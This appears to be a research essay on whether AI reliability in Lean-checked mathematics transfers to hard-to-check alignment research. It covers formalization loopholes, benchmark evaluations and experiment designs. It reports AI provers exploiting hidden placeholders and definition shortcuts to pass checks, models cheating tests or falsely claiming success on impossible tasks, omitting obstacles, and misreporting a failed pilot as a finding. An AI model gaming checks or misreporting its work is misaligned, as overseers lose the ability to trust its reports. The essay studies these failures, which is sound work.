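To check a theorem, the kernel works out what the proof establishes and compares this with the statement. Suppose the statement is that n × n is even whenever n is even. The proof might apply the library theorem that if a is even, then a × b is even. The kernel puts n in place of both a and b, confirms that the proof uses the assumption that n is even to meet the library theorem's condition, and obtains "n × n is even". This matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the theorem.

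The kernel checks a proof the same way wherever it came from. People usually build Lean proofs with tactics, which are programs that fill in the detailed steps, and AI systems now write much of the code. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a checker, explains that the kernel is separate so that users don't have to trust any of this. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes the first complete alternative to the official kernel. This alternative can recheck all of Mathlib, Lean's main library, and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one.

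A proof can also rest on axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, and a simple command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so a reader can see whether the author has added others.

The kernel can't check whether the formal statement matches the claim in the prose, so a person has to.

### A trivial proof of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone writes it in Lean like this:

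```
def IsPrime (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∀ d, 1 < d → d < n → ¬ d ∣ n

theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h1 : Even n) (h2 : 2 < n) :
  ∃ p, IsPrime p ∧ IsPrime (n - p)
```

Under the definition, a number is prime if no number strictly between 1 and itself divides it. The theorem is that for every even n above 2, there is a prime p such that n − p is also prime. This looks right, since p and n − p add up to n.

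But ℕ stands for the natural numbers, which have no negatives, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 4 − 5 is 0. The careless definition also counts 0 as prime, because there are no numbers strictly between 1 and 0. The conjecture can therefore be "proved" for n = 4 with p = 5, since 5 and 4 − 5 both count as prime. There is always a prime larger than n, so the same trick works for every n.

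The kernel would accept this proof, and so would any other correct checker. The list of axioms would look normal. Either mistake alone would do much less damage. With the usual definition of a prime, n − p would have to be at least 2, so p would be smaller than n and the subtraction would be ordinary. If the theorem were instead stated using two "primes" that add up to n, counting 0 and 1 as prime would make it somewhat easier to prove but not trivial.

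An added assumption can have the same effect. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a problem in which N had to be the smallest period of a repeating sequence. The formal version required that no number below N be a period. But 0 is below N, and every sequence repeats after zero places, so no sequence could meet the condition. Any conclusion follows from a condition that nothing can meet, so the theorem was true but applied to no sequence.

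### How common the gaps are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions totaling about 10,000 problems. They found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, including false statements, statements with impossible conditions and unsound axioms. The versions overlap, so this count doesn't give an error rate. The checks can't determine whether a statement captures its author's intention. In one case, the formal version of a textbook exercise left out the condition that a space is finite-dimensional, which the result needs.

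Experts make these mistakes too. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a formalization in kinetic theory where a statement held only because a class of functions it referred to contained just the zero function. Lean had accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the problem.

AI systems can also exploit such gaps. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2026 paper by Paglieri and colleagues. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* describes a swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks (48%) passed because of a shortcut in a definition and had no real proof. This kind of shortcut doesn't show up in the list of axioms, because it changes the theorem's meaning without adding an assumption.

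A few defective statements can account for many of an AI system's proofs, because trivial statements are the easiest to prove. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a defect makes 50 of 1,000 formal statements trivially true. The system proves all 50 and some share of the other 950. The smaller that share is, the larger the fraction of its proofs that are of defective statements.

| Share of sound statements it can prove | Sound statements proved | Trivial statements proved | Share of proofs that are of trivial statements |
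| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 855 | 50 | about 6% |
| 50% | 475 | 50 | about 10% |
| 10% | 95 | 50 | about 34% |
| 2% | 19 | 50 | about 72% |

The same 5% of bad statements matters far more when the problems are hard. Anyone who gets an unexpectedly short Lean proof of a famous conjecture should therefore reread the statement before celebrating. (Other defects make a statement impossible to prove, which makes a system look worse than it is.)

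### Placeholders

Vamshi and Yang originally had 44 problems, not 25. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a proof, which tells Lean to assume the claim for now. The usual test accepts a proof if it compiles and the word "sorry" doesn't appear in it. But a bug in older versions of Lean could make one tactic leave a hidden placeholder in the finished theorem. Vamshi and Yang listed the axioms behind every proof that compiled and found that 19 of the 44 relied on the placeholder, which left 25.

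With 32 attempts per problem instead of 128, the audit removed 11 of 27 proofs. More searching produced more real proofs but also more fake ones. Vamshi and Yang found no fake proofs from the two other models they tested, so the audit doesn't show that all AI provers produce them. Their search method seems to have amplified a tendency that DeepSeek's model already had. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

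The shortcuts in definitions are more worrying than the placeholders, because finding a bad definition requires someone to understand what it should have been. One command found all 19 placeholders.

### Checking a proof without trusting its author

Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as proofs deliberately written to mislead the user, and recommends checking them with a tool called comparator. Someone trustworthy writes a file that contains the theorem's statement and no proof. The AI system submits its proof in a separate file, which comparator processes in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can't interfere with the result. Comparator then checks that the theorem's statement is exactly the same in both files, including every definition it depends on, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it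 also requires several independently written kernels to accept the proof.

The table shows which problems each kind of check would reveal.

| Problem | List of axioms | Comparator | A person reading the formal statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The proof relies on a placeholder or an extra axiom | Yes | Yes | No |
| The AI system has changed a definition in the statement | No | Yes | Possibly |
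| The trusted statement contains a careless definition or an impossible condition | No | No | Possibly |
| The prose proof differs from the Lean proof | No | No | No |

Comparator can't check a definition that the task leaves the AI system to write, because there is no trusted version to compare it with. Its guarantee also depends on Lean's logic being sound, the sandbox being secure and the kernels not all sharing a bug. These assumptions seem much safer than assuming that the trusted statement contains no mistakes.

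But the formal statement is usually short. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether smooth flows can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved two official versions of the problem, which *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) sums up in a few lines. The first is that for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force, both of which die away at large distances, every smooth solution with bounded energy breaks down. The second is the same claim for a flow that repeats in space. An expert can compare a formal statement with these descriptions without reading the proof, but also has to look up the definitions it uses.

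The proof is much longer. OpenAI's paper has 166 pages, and the Lean version has about 230,000 lines, according to Liu. According to the company, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and the Lean version took another 17. Mathematicians hadn't finished reviewing the paper when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote about it later that month, but the Lean proof settled the matter much sooner, as with the Riemann hypothesis.

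### The Navier–Stokes translation dispute

OpenAI published a prose proof and a Lean proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that the Lean proof doesn't show that the prose proof is correct. They accept that Lean shows the theorem to be true, and they don't claim that the prose proof is wrong. The paper's main examples concern steps inside the proof, although Liu describes the dispute as one about whether the formal statement captures the informal one.

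In their first example, they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof wrongly factorized the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1, while this factorization gives −1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that the "translation" compiled might conclude that the original proof was sound.

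The final Lean proof can differ from the prose because the AI system keeps revising the Lean proof until the kernel accepts it, and the procedure doesn't require the result to follow the prose. If the prose is wrong, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof the kernel accepts.

In OpenAI's paper, one lemma bounds m derivatives of a function in terms of m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. The paper's stronger version still looks sound. It breaks the function into waves of different frequencies k, and with m + 4 derivatives available, the contribution of each wave shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|³. In two dimensions, about r frequencies lie at distance r from zero, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/r², which is finite. The extra derivative in the Lean version gives a series that shrinks faster. The mismatch doesn't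 necessarily mean that either version is wrong, and the Lean proof shows that the weaker bound is enough for the theorem.

The second example is a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean proof reaches a different bound from the prose proof, by a different argument. For instance, the prose cites a published theorem about a mathematical operation, while the Lean proof uses a simpler fact about it. Bastounis and colleagues checked both examples by hand. GPT-6 Astra had also reported each mismatch within about three and a half minutes, although the researchers had told it in their prompts that they suspected one.

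OpenAI's repository describes its contents as formalizations of the paper's "results". This suggests an answer to the criticism, since a different proof of the same theorem still formalizes the result. That answer works well for the main theorem but less well for the lemma, which is also a result in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a program that always translates correctly, but an expert can still compare a particular statement with its translation. It would be more of an obstacle to fully automating the comparison.

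The theorem is proved even if the paper's prose is flawed. The dispute matters to mathematicians who want to use something from the paper other than its main theorem. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the first two follow-up papers take OpenAI's construction as stated and study what it depends on. A mistake in the prose can carry over into work of this kind. Readers of conceptual alignment research are usually in the same position as these mathematicians, because the value of that research lies mostly in the argument.

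### How much credit the model deserves

The model deserves credit for finding a machine-checked proof, but we know the proof is correct because of the checker. This supports the view that we can infer little about AI's alignment research from its success in mathematics. It also means that a Lean proof is weak evidence that the model was right before the check. In the polynomial example, a wrong prose proof led to a valid Lean proof, just as a correct one would have. So when a company releases a Lean proof alongside a paper, as OpenAI did for many of its October results, outsiders can't tell how much the model had to repair along the way.

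People who expect AI's success in mathematics to carry over to alignment research need to show that models are often right without the checker. There is some evidence of this from First Proof's October round, in which reviewers judged seven of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers correct. Companies could provide more by keeping the first prose draft of every proof and reporting how often formalizing it in Lean required corrections. If the corrections were rare and minor, the model's reliability would depend less on the checker, and it would be more plausible that the model would remain somewhat reliable without one.

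The shortcuts somewhat support the view that errors in mathematics predict worse errors in alignment research. Ammanamanchi and colleagues predict that provers trained by reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that increases their reward. Vamshi and Yang's results don't justify a prediction that strong, since only one of their three models exploited the bug. But that model, DeepSeek's, did so in a field where work is checked unusually strictly. An alignment paper that only has to convince a reviewer offers many more loopholes, and there is no command that lists them.

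Writing the statement is the part of formal mathematics that most resembles conceptual alignment research. A model has to decide what an informal claim means and express it exactly, and the kernel can't check whether it has done so. Older models did this poorly. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a 2025 benchmark for which models translated problems into Lean. An automatic filter for meaning rejected most of the translations that Lean had accepted, and experts then found more errors in the rest. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest having people or AI agents compare statements with the intended claims, then rechecking a random sample to estimate how often each makes mistakes. If current models did well on such a test, with statements they hadn't seen before, that would be better evidence about alignment research than another machine-checked proof.

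## Whether reliability on checkable tasks extends to tasks nobody can check

Amodei thinks training on mathematics and code already improves models at work that nobody can score automatically. Wentworth thinks ability at one kind of problem could easily fail to carry over to the other. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by training a model on mathematics alone and measuring what else changes.

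### Training on mathematics and testing everything else

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, did this with Qwen3-14B-Base, a small open model. They trained copies of it on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Another learned by imitating a larger model's solutions, excluding those with wrong answers. They then tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

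| Benchmarks | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics (4) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Other reasoning, such as science, coding and planning (4) | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions (4) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 where this table has 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

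Imitation and reinforcement learning both taught the model a lot of mathematics, but imitation more than halved its scores on tasks that need little reasoning, while reinforcement learning raised them. Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models. Most of those that did well in mathematics did not carry their gains over to other tasks, though the ones trained by reinforcement learning were consistently better at this.

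The 21-point gain on other reasoning probably overstates the transfer. Much of it comes from one planning benchmark, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Imitation training raised the same score to 68.6, so the original model may have had a simple problem with that benchmark, such as answering in the wrong format, that almost any further training would fix. The average gain on the other three benchmarks was about 9.5 points.

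*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reports similar training on two models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model got better and the other got worse, even though they had trained on identical problems. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help on every task. So we can't reliably predict whether a model got better or worse at other tasks just from knowing that it improved at mathematics.

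Other studies disagree about which tasks benefit from training in other fields. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), training on mathematics raised average scores on puzzles from about 9% to between 21% and 24%, but made coding worse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), logic and puzzles hardly responded to training in any other field. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that mathematics, code and science gained the most from such training, and suggests this is because models learn a great deal about these subjects in pretraining, which reinforcement learning then brings out. If so, transfer to alignment research depends on how much good alignment reasoning the model learned in pretraining, which may be little because the field is young and its literature is small.

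These experiments provide very little evidence about honesty. Huan and colleagues scored everything by accuracy, which leaves out calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Their closest measure of honesty was HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognize made-up content. Reinforcement learning raised that score by only 5 points, from 35.7 to 40.7, compared with 26 points in mathematics. A model that recognizes fabrications in someone else's text may also still produce its own.

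### How training changes the choice of method

To explain the mixed results, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to sort Qwen's answers to 240 questions, 16 per question, by the method each answer followed. After training on mathematics, the average number of different methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Training also added some methods, and 12.7% of the trained model's answers used one that didn't appear in any of the original model's 16 answers to the same question.

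In their mathematical account, a model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Let S be the set of strategies that training rewarded most on problems resembling the new question, and M the set of strategies that would work on it. If training continues to its idealized limit, the model drops every strategy outside S and keeps the others in their old proportions:

chance of picking a working strategy after training = (earlier chance of picking one in both S and M) / (earlier chance of picking one in S)

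For example, suppose a model calculates 50% of the time, looks for a counterexample 20% of the time and questions what the numbers measure the other 30%. Training on mathematics rewards the first two behaviours, which make up S, so the probability of S before training is 70%.

| What works on the new question | Chance before training | Chance after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calculating | 50% | about 71% |
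| Looking for a counterexample or questioning the measurement | 50% | about 29% |
| Only questioning the measurement | 30% | 0% |

The question of whether an honesty test measures honesty belongs in the last row. Real training stops well short of the limit, so the chance wouldn't fall to zero. But the example shows how a model could get better at mathematics and worse at alignment research without losing any knowledge.

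The effect depends on how closely the model's internal representation of the new question resembles its representations of the training problems. If there is no overlap, training on mathematics doesn't change the model's strategies for alignment questions. Amodei could also reply that companies now train on a much wider range of tasks, some of which reward questioning a measurement, such as a coding task with a broken test. These small experiments can't settle whether such tasks are common enough to matter.

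Cheng and colleagues also compared the chance that a single answer is right with the chance that at least one of 1,024 answers is. Most often, training raised the single-answer rate and lowered the 1,024-answer rate, especially in mathematics. On a task called BoxNet, where the original Qwen model rarely succeeded, training raised both the single-answer rate, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the 1,024-answer rate, from 34% to 51%. Finding a right answer among 1,024 requires a way to check them, which conceptual alignment research lacks, so only the single-answer rate matters there.

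These studies only use benchmarks with answers that somebody can score, so they measure transfer from one checkable task to another. Transfer should be easiest between such tasks, but it was still unreliable.

### The same models on different kinds of work

The most capable models are a better test of Amodei's claim because their training has been far broader. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines benchmark results into indices for different fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but the leader in mathematics didn't lead in software, even though both fields have good automatic checks.

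Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, which has no answer key. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round from October in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including graphic design, short research reports and research design. Each model got one attempt, no human help and roughly the context that a new employee would get. Epoch's staff judged the results against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee.

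In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. The paper counts this as failing because Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement.

One of the failures would be serious in alignment research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An alignment researcher who made the same mistake might report that a model never reveals a hidden goal, when the output limit had cut the model off before it could answer. GPT-6 Astra made the mistake in the same month that First Proof's reviewers judged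 seven of its ten research-level proofs correct.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round of tests in November. None of the six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 was 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

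The lack of a pass on any task is weaker evidence against transfer than it sounds, because work that meets most of the rubric still fails. Before the October round, Epoch had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, so the remaining tasks lean toward things models can't yet do. Epoch also grades against its own opinion of good work, which includes house style. The results fit partial transfer well. Models can do most of what an employer wants on judgement-heavy work, but they still fall short in some ways, including in interpreting their own results correctly.

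### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides the best evidence for transfer to research judgement. It gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

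*TasteVal* shows that models can make good judgment calls when those calls lead to a result that someone can score. It tested models on choosing which experiment to run, a matter of taste that many people expected AI systems to be bad at for years. The experiments themselves supplied the ground truth, because a bad choice wastes a measurable amount of computing power. Much empirical alignment research depends on judgment calls of this kind, but deciding what a result implies about a future model is not one of them.

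A similarly named benchmark, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), comes closer to that. It asked models to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Nobody had carried out the proposals, so the ground truth was the opinion of experienced safety researchers. Before talking to each other, the researchers agreed on only about 53% of comparisons, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and kept only the preferences the researchers felt strongly about, which raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores raised it to 77% and left 92 pairs.

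Claude Fable 5 did best, getting about 55 of 92 pairs right (60%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, and since Fable 5 was the best of many models, some of its lead may be luck. It scored 69% on a set of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though they were among the strongest models on general agentic work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with people.

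Agreement with experts is also a limited measure of correctness, because experts can be wrong. If the researchers' shared preference is correct for 80% of pairs, a model that always picks the better proposal will score 80%, while a model that copies all their preferences, including the mistaken ones, will score 100%. Training on such a benchmark could therefore teach a model to copy the researchers' mistakes. In a comment under *TASTE*, one of its authors says it is unclear whether improving on one hard-to-verify research benchmark would help with others, and thinks models would be much stronger by now if that were easy.

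The same weakness appears outside AI safety. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026), eleven leading models barely beat chance when judging research pitches in management. Models did much better after further training on journals' publication decisions. Training may therefore be able to fix poor research judgement where a long record of decisions exists. But journal decisions are a form of approval, and management journals have made many more of them than alignment researchers have.

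*TasteVal* and *TASTE* report different results, but they tested different models, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, roughly as Wentworth would predict, models beat experts where experiments could show who was right and lagged behind them where answers could be judged only by opinion.

### Candour on hard and impossible tasks

Any claim to have completed an impossible task is false, just as any claim to have proved a false statement is. GPT-5.5 claimed success on 29% of impossible coding tasks, so that figure directly measures c, the share of failures that a model passes off as successes. Bowkis and colleagues also cite a figure of 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but that is how often the model tried to cheat the tests, so the two figures don't show which model was more honest.

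How readily models admit failure also varies with the situation. In First Proof's June round, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro apparently admitted no failures, under a prompt that discouraged it from doing so. In October, when wrong answers lost points, Siege declined most of the problems it couldn't solve. Siege used a different model, so the penalty may not explain the difference. Such a penalty also requires a referee who can identify wrong answers, so it can't be applied to questions nobody can check.

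Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research observed that AI systems oversell mostly on large and difficult tasks, so more capable models might oversell less because they fail less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, gives mixed evidence on this. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra, and scored about the same on most of the company's alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

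An omission is harder to spot than a false claim, because the reader has no sentence to check. AI's failures in office work may also be getting harder to spot. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved 3%. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or returned unusable results, which anyone would notice. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would find only by combining several sources, which is the pattern Demski worried about in proofs.

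### Not trying and not being able

A model may give a wrong answer because it isn't aiming for a correct one, and so presents an answer that it has recognized as wrong or could easily have found to be wrong. It may also give a wrong answer because it can't do any better and can't detect the mistake.

Changing the instructions helps to distinguish the two. If adding a sentence to the prompt makes GPT-6.2 mention the missing file, the model was already able to mention it. Scores near chance on *TASTE* look more like inability, since a model gains nothing by picking the worse proposal. Fable 5 scored 48% on *TASTE* when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, though with 92 pairs this difference could be partly noise. If the difference is real, judging proposals benefits from longer reasoning, unlike the fuzzy tasks that Leike suspected had held Anthropic back. GPT-6 Astra's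 misread pilot could belong in either group, because the model may not have looked into why the runs failed, or may have looked and misunderstood.

Honesty can't fix the second kind of failure. Let u be the share of a model's failures that it can't recognize as failures. A perfectly honest model admits all the others, so c can fall to u but no lower. Putting u into the earlier formula for the flaw rate gives the lowest rate that honesty alone can achieve:

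lowest f = (1 − s)u / (s + (1 − s)u)

The table takes a model that gets 30% of the questions right, so s is 0.3. The values of u are invented.

| Share of its failures the model can't recognize (u) | Flaw rate of a perfectly honest model |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | about 19% |
| 0.5 | about 54% |
| 0.9 | about 68% |

In mathematics, a model can catch most of its own errors, because it can recheck a proof step by step or run it through Lean. Epoch's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work suggests that they miss a larger share of their errors in research. If so, asking a model to review its own alignment paper, or sincerely asking it whether the paper is right, would catch only some of the errors.

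Developers are likely to reduce cheating and overselling sooner than errors nobody can detect, because cheating and overselling show up on everyday coding tasks, where users notice and complain. Once those complaints stop, a model will seem trustworthy, and people may give it harder questions. Its remaining errors would then be the ones that neither it nor its users can detect.

### Why nobody can measure this transfer directly

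To find out whether ability carries over to a task, someone has to score the model on that task. If nobody can do that, a good result looks the same as a convincing bad one.

Bowkis and colleagues describe the problem using a true task and a training proxy, which is a related task that is easier to train for. Their example of a true task is designing an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly. The proxy is predicting the results of existing honesty tests. A model that predicts these results well may have understood what makes other models honest or dishonest, and should then also be good at designing a new test. It may instead have learned how models behave on those particular tests. In that case, if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the model will still score just as well in training, and the experiment it designs will look just as good to anyone who relies on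 the same tests.

Researchers could in principle address this in two ways. They could learn enough about how training generalizes that they can predict the result without observing it. Or they could get better at judging the true task, for instance by splitting it into parts that are easier for people to judge. In one version, two AI systems debate until their dispute narrows to a single point, which a person then decides. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing methods are ready, because some parts will still need judgement on which experts disagree, and the methods don't include a way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

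In the meantime, they suggest experiments on substitute tasks for which someone knows the right answer. In one kind, non-experts supervise an AI system on a task that only experts can judge, and experts then grade the output. The non-experts are in the same position as an alignment researcher supervising work beyond their understanding, except that someone can check the result. The weakness of this method is that the model may have learned from experts' feedback on similar work, whereas there are no experts on the behaviour of a superintelligence to give such feedback.

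The other kind is research that people finished after the model's training data ends. Researchers could give an AI agent the notes, code and meeting records from the middle of a project, ask it to carry on, and compare its conclusions with the project's findings and its performance with people's. Newer models' training data runs until recently, so few finished projects qualify. Bowkis and colleagues therefore suggest using weaker models with earlier cut-off dates for some of this work, although this would reveal less about the models people want to rely on. Finished projects are also a biased sample because they reached an answer, and the hardest alignment questions may be hard because no project can answer them.

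### How an experiment with mathematics would run

Mathematics is convenient for such experiments because researchers can know the answer and hide the fact that they can check it. Most evidence so far mixes up how hard a task is with how easily people can check it. The following design would separate them:

1. Collect theorems that mathematicians have proved but not yet published, all from one field, say topology. Alter some of them so that they are false.
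2. Make three copies of one model. Train the first on proofs from other fields that Lean has checked. Train the second on proofs from the same other fields, but reward it for ratings by non-experts. Leave the third as it is.
3. Have each copy write prose proofs without access to Lean. For a random half of the statements, tell it that someone will translate the proof into Lean step by step and reject it if a step fails. For the rest, tell it that a non-expert will read the proof and decide.
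4. Ask for the probability that each proof is correct, and let the model decline.
5. Have non-experts accept or reject every proof. Then have topologists grade all of them, without knowing which copy wrote which.

Because statements and messages are paired at random, both halves are equally hard on average. Any difference between them beyond chance must come from how the model expects people to check its work. Comparing the copies shows what the training did. Non-experts' verdicts give a detection rate, and the probabilities from step 4 show whether the model recognizes its own failures.

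| Possible result | What it would suggest |
| --- | --- |
| The Lean-trained copy makes fewer errors than the untrained one, whichever reader it expects | Reliability carries over to a new field and doesn't depend on an expected check |
| Its advantage disappears when it expects a non-expert | It can be right but doesn't always try |
| The copy trained on ratings persuades more non-experts but is right no more often | Wentworth is right about what human approval rewards |
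| The Lean-trained copy proves more theorems but is just as confident in its wrong proofs | Ability carries over and calibration doesn't |

If the flaw rate were 20% with one message and 30% with the other, the experiment would need about 290 proofs with each message, or 580 from each copy, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. First Proof needed about 30 experts to referee 39 proofs. Graduate-level exercises would be more practical than research problems because one competent grader could check many of them, but current models might make too few errors on exercises for the comparison to work. The researchers would have to choose problems that the models still get wrong fairly often.

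Writing a proof is still a crisp task, even when the model doesn't expect a strict check. A second stage could use questions of mathematical judgement, such as which of two approaches to an open problem will succeed, or whether a conjecture is true. Researchers would take these questions from projects that ended after the model's training cutoff and score the answers against the outcomes. Claude's 0.05% forecast for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was a bad answer to a question of this kind. A single forecast proves little, but a few hundred would show whether the Lean-trained copy had better judgement than the untrained one or only wrote better proofs.

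Failure at this stage would be more informative than success. If training on proofs didn't improve judgement about mathematics, there would be little reason to expect it to improve judgement about alignment. If judgement about mathematics did improve, researchers could try the same copies on finished alignment projects, which differ from proofs in both subject and kind of task.

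## How much alignment research can be checked, and what AI systems have produced in it

Some alignment research is mathematics, and Lean can check it as strictly as any other theorem. Some consists of experiments that produce a score. The rest depends on judgement, including any overall claim that a company's models are safe. AI systems have contributed to all three kinds, and the errors that checks miss differ greatly between them.

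### Theorems about trust

Demski, who complained about fake proofs in early 2025, later spent two months doing mathematics with Claude Opus 4.8. *What comes with cheap math?* describes how Demski and Anson Berns tried to work out when a person can justifiably trust an AI system. They model the person and the AI system as logical inductors, idealized reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Berns worked mainly on negative results and Demski on positive ones.

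They adapted their criterion for trust from a philosophy paper called *Deference Done Better*. Roughly, you trust an adviser if this holds for every quantity X and every threshold t:

your estimate of X, once you learn that the adviser's estimate is at least t, is also at least t

For example, let X be 1 if a planned AI system is safe and 0 if it isn't, so that an estimate of X is the probability that the system is safe, and let t be 0.9. You meet the condition if, after learning that the adviser puts this probability at 90% or more, you would also put it at 90% or more. If you think only 70% of the systems the adviser rates this highly are safe, you don't trust the adviser in this sense.

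Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but at the time of writing hadn't read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Demski questioned AI systems about whether the Lean code really formalized the English claims, and worked through the arguments as one would in an ordinary paper. This revealed the big gaps between claim and formal statement mentioned earlier, and Demski expects there are more. The method relies partly on a model's description of its own work, so nobody knows what share of the gaps it catches.

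Demski points out that results are easy to fudge by adding assumptions. For example, proving that a training scheme produces a trustworthy AI is much easier if the theorem includes the assumption that the AI's reports are accurate.

A faithful formal statement may still describe the world poorly. Lean doesn't check whether the code matches the written explanation, whether the explanation matches what the researcher had in mind, or whether what the researcher had in mind matches reality.

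Demski lists several limits of this model. It covers whether the feedback an AI receives points to the right goal, but not whether the trained AI adopts that goal. It also ignores self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose an AI adviser predicts that a bank will fail, and the bank fails because customers hear the prediction and withdraw their money. The adviser does well on a criterion based on accuracy, even though it caused the harm. Someone could therefore cite a correctly proved theorem as a reason to trust a system it doesn't describe, and the error could go undetected.

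AI's record in mathematics is a fair guide to whether such proofs are valid. It is a much weaker guide to whether logical inductors are good stand-ins for people and language models, and the project's value to alignment depends on that. The ease of producing mathematics with AI may even make it harder for outsiders to judge whether they are good stand-ins. In the past, an economist who published an impressive mathematical model had probably thought about it at length, but an AI system will now produce impressive mathematics for almost any idea.

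Demski thinks Claude has become capable enough to keep a project like this moving, but can't confidently say that AI made the work faster. Much of the time went into understanding the results and rewriting them by hand, and Demski expected a rough draft to take at least two more weeks.

### A theorem about how models learn

Resolution, the organization where Geoffrey Irving is chief scientist, uses AI mathematics for a different part of alignment theory. Irving says it is pursuing a portfolio of bets on the safety of superintelligence. Its agents have now formalized in Lean the resolution of singularities, a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964. The organization is partly named after this theorem.

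The theorem concerns shapes defined by polynomial equations. The curve y² = x³, for example, has a sharp point at the origin. Setting x = t² and y = t³ describes the same curve using a single number t, which runs along a straight line with no sharp point. Hironaka proved that something similar is possible for every such shape over the real or complex numbers.

Sharp points and crossings matter in machine learning because the parameter settings that fit the data best often form a shape that has them. For example, a toy model might have two adjustable numbers, a and b, each between −1 and 1, and a loss (its error on the data) that depends on them in one of three ways.

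| Loss | Settings with zero loss | Share of all settings with a loss below 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a² + b² | A single point | about 0.008% |
| a² | A line | 1% |
| a²b² | Two lines that cross | about 5.6% |

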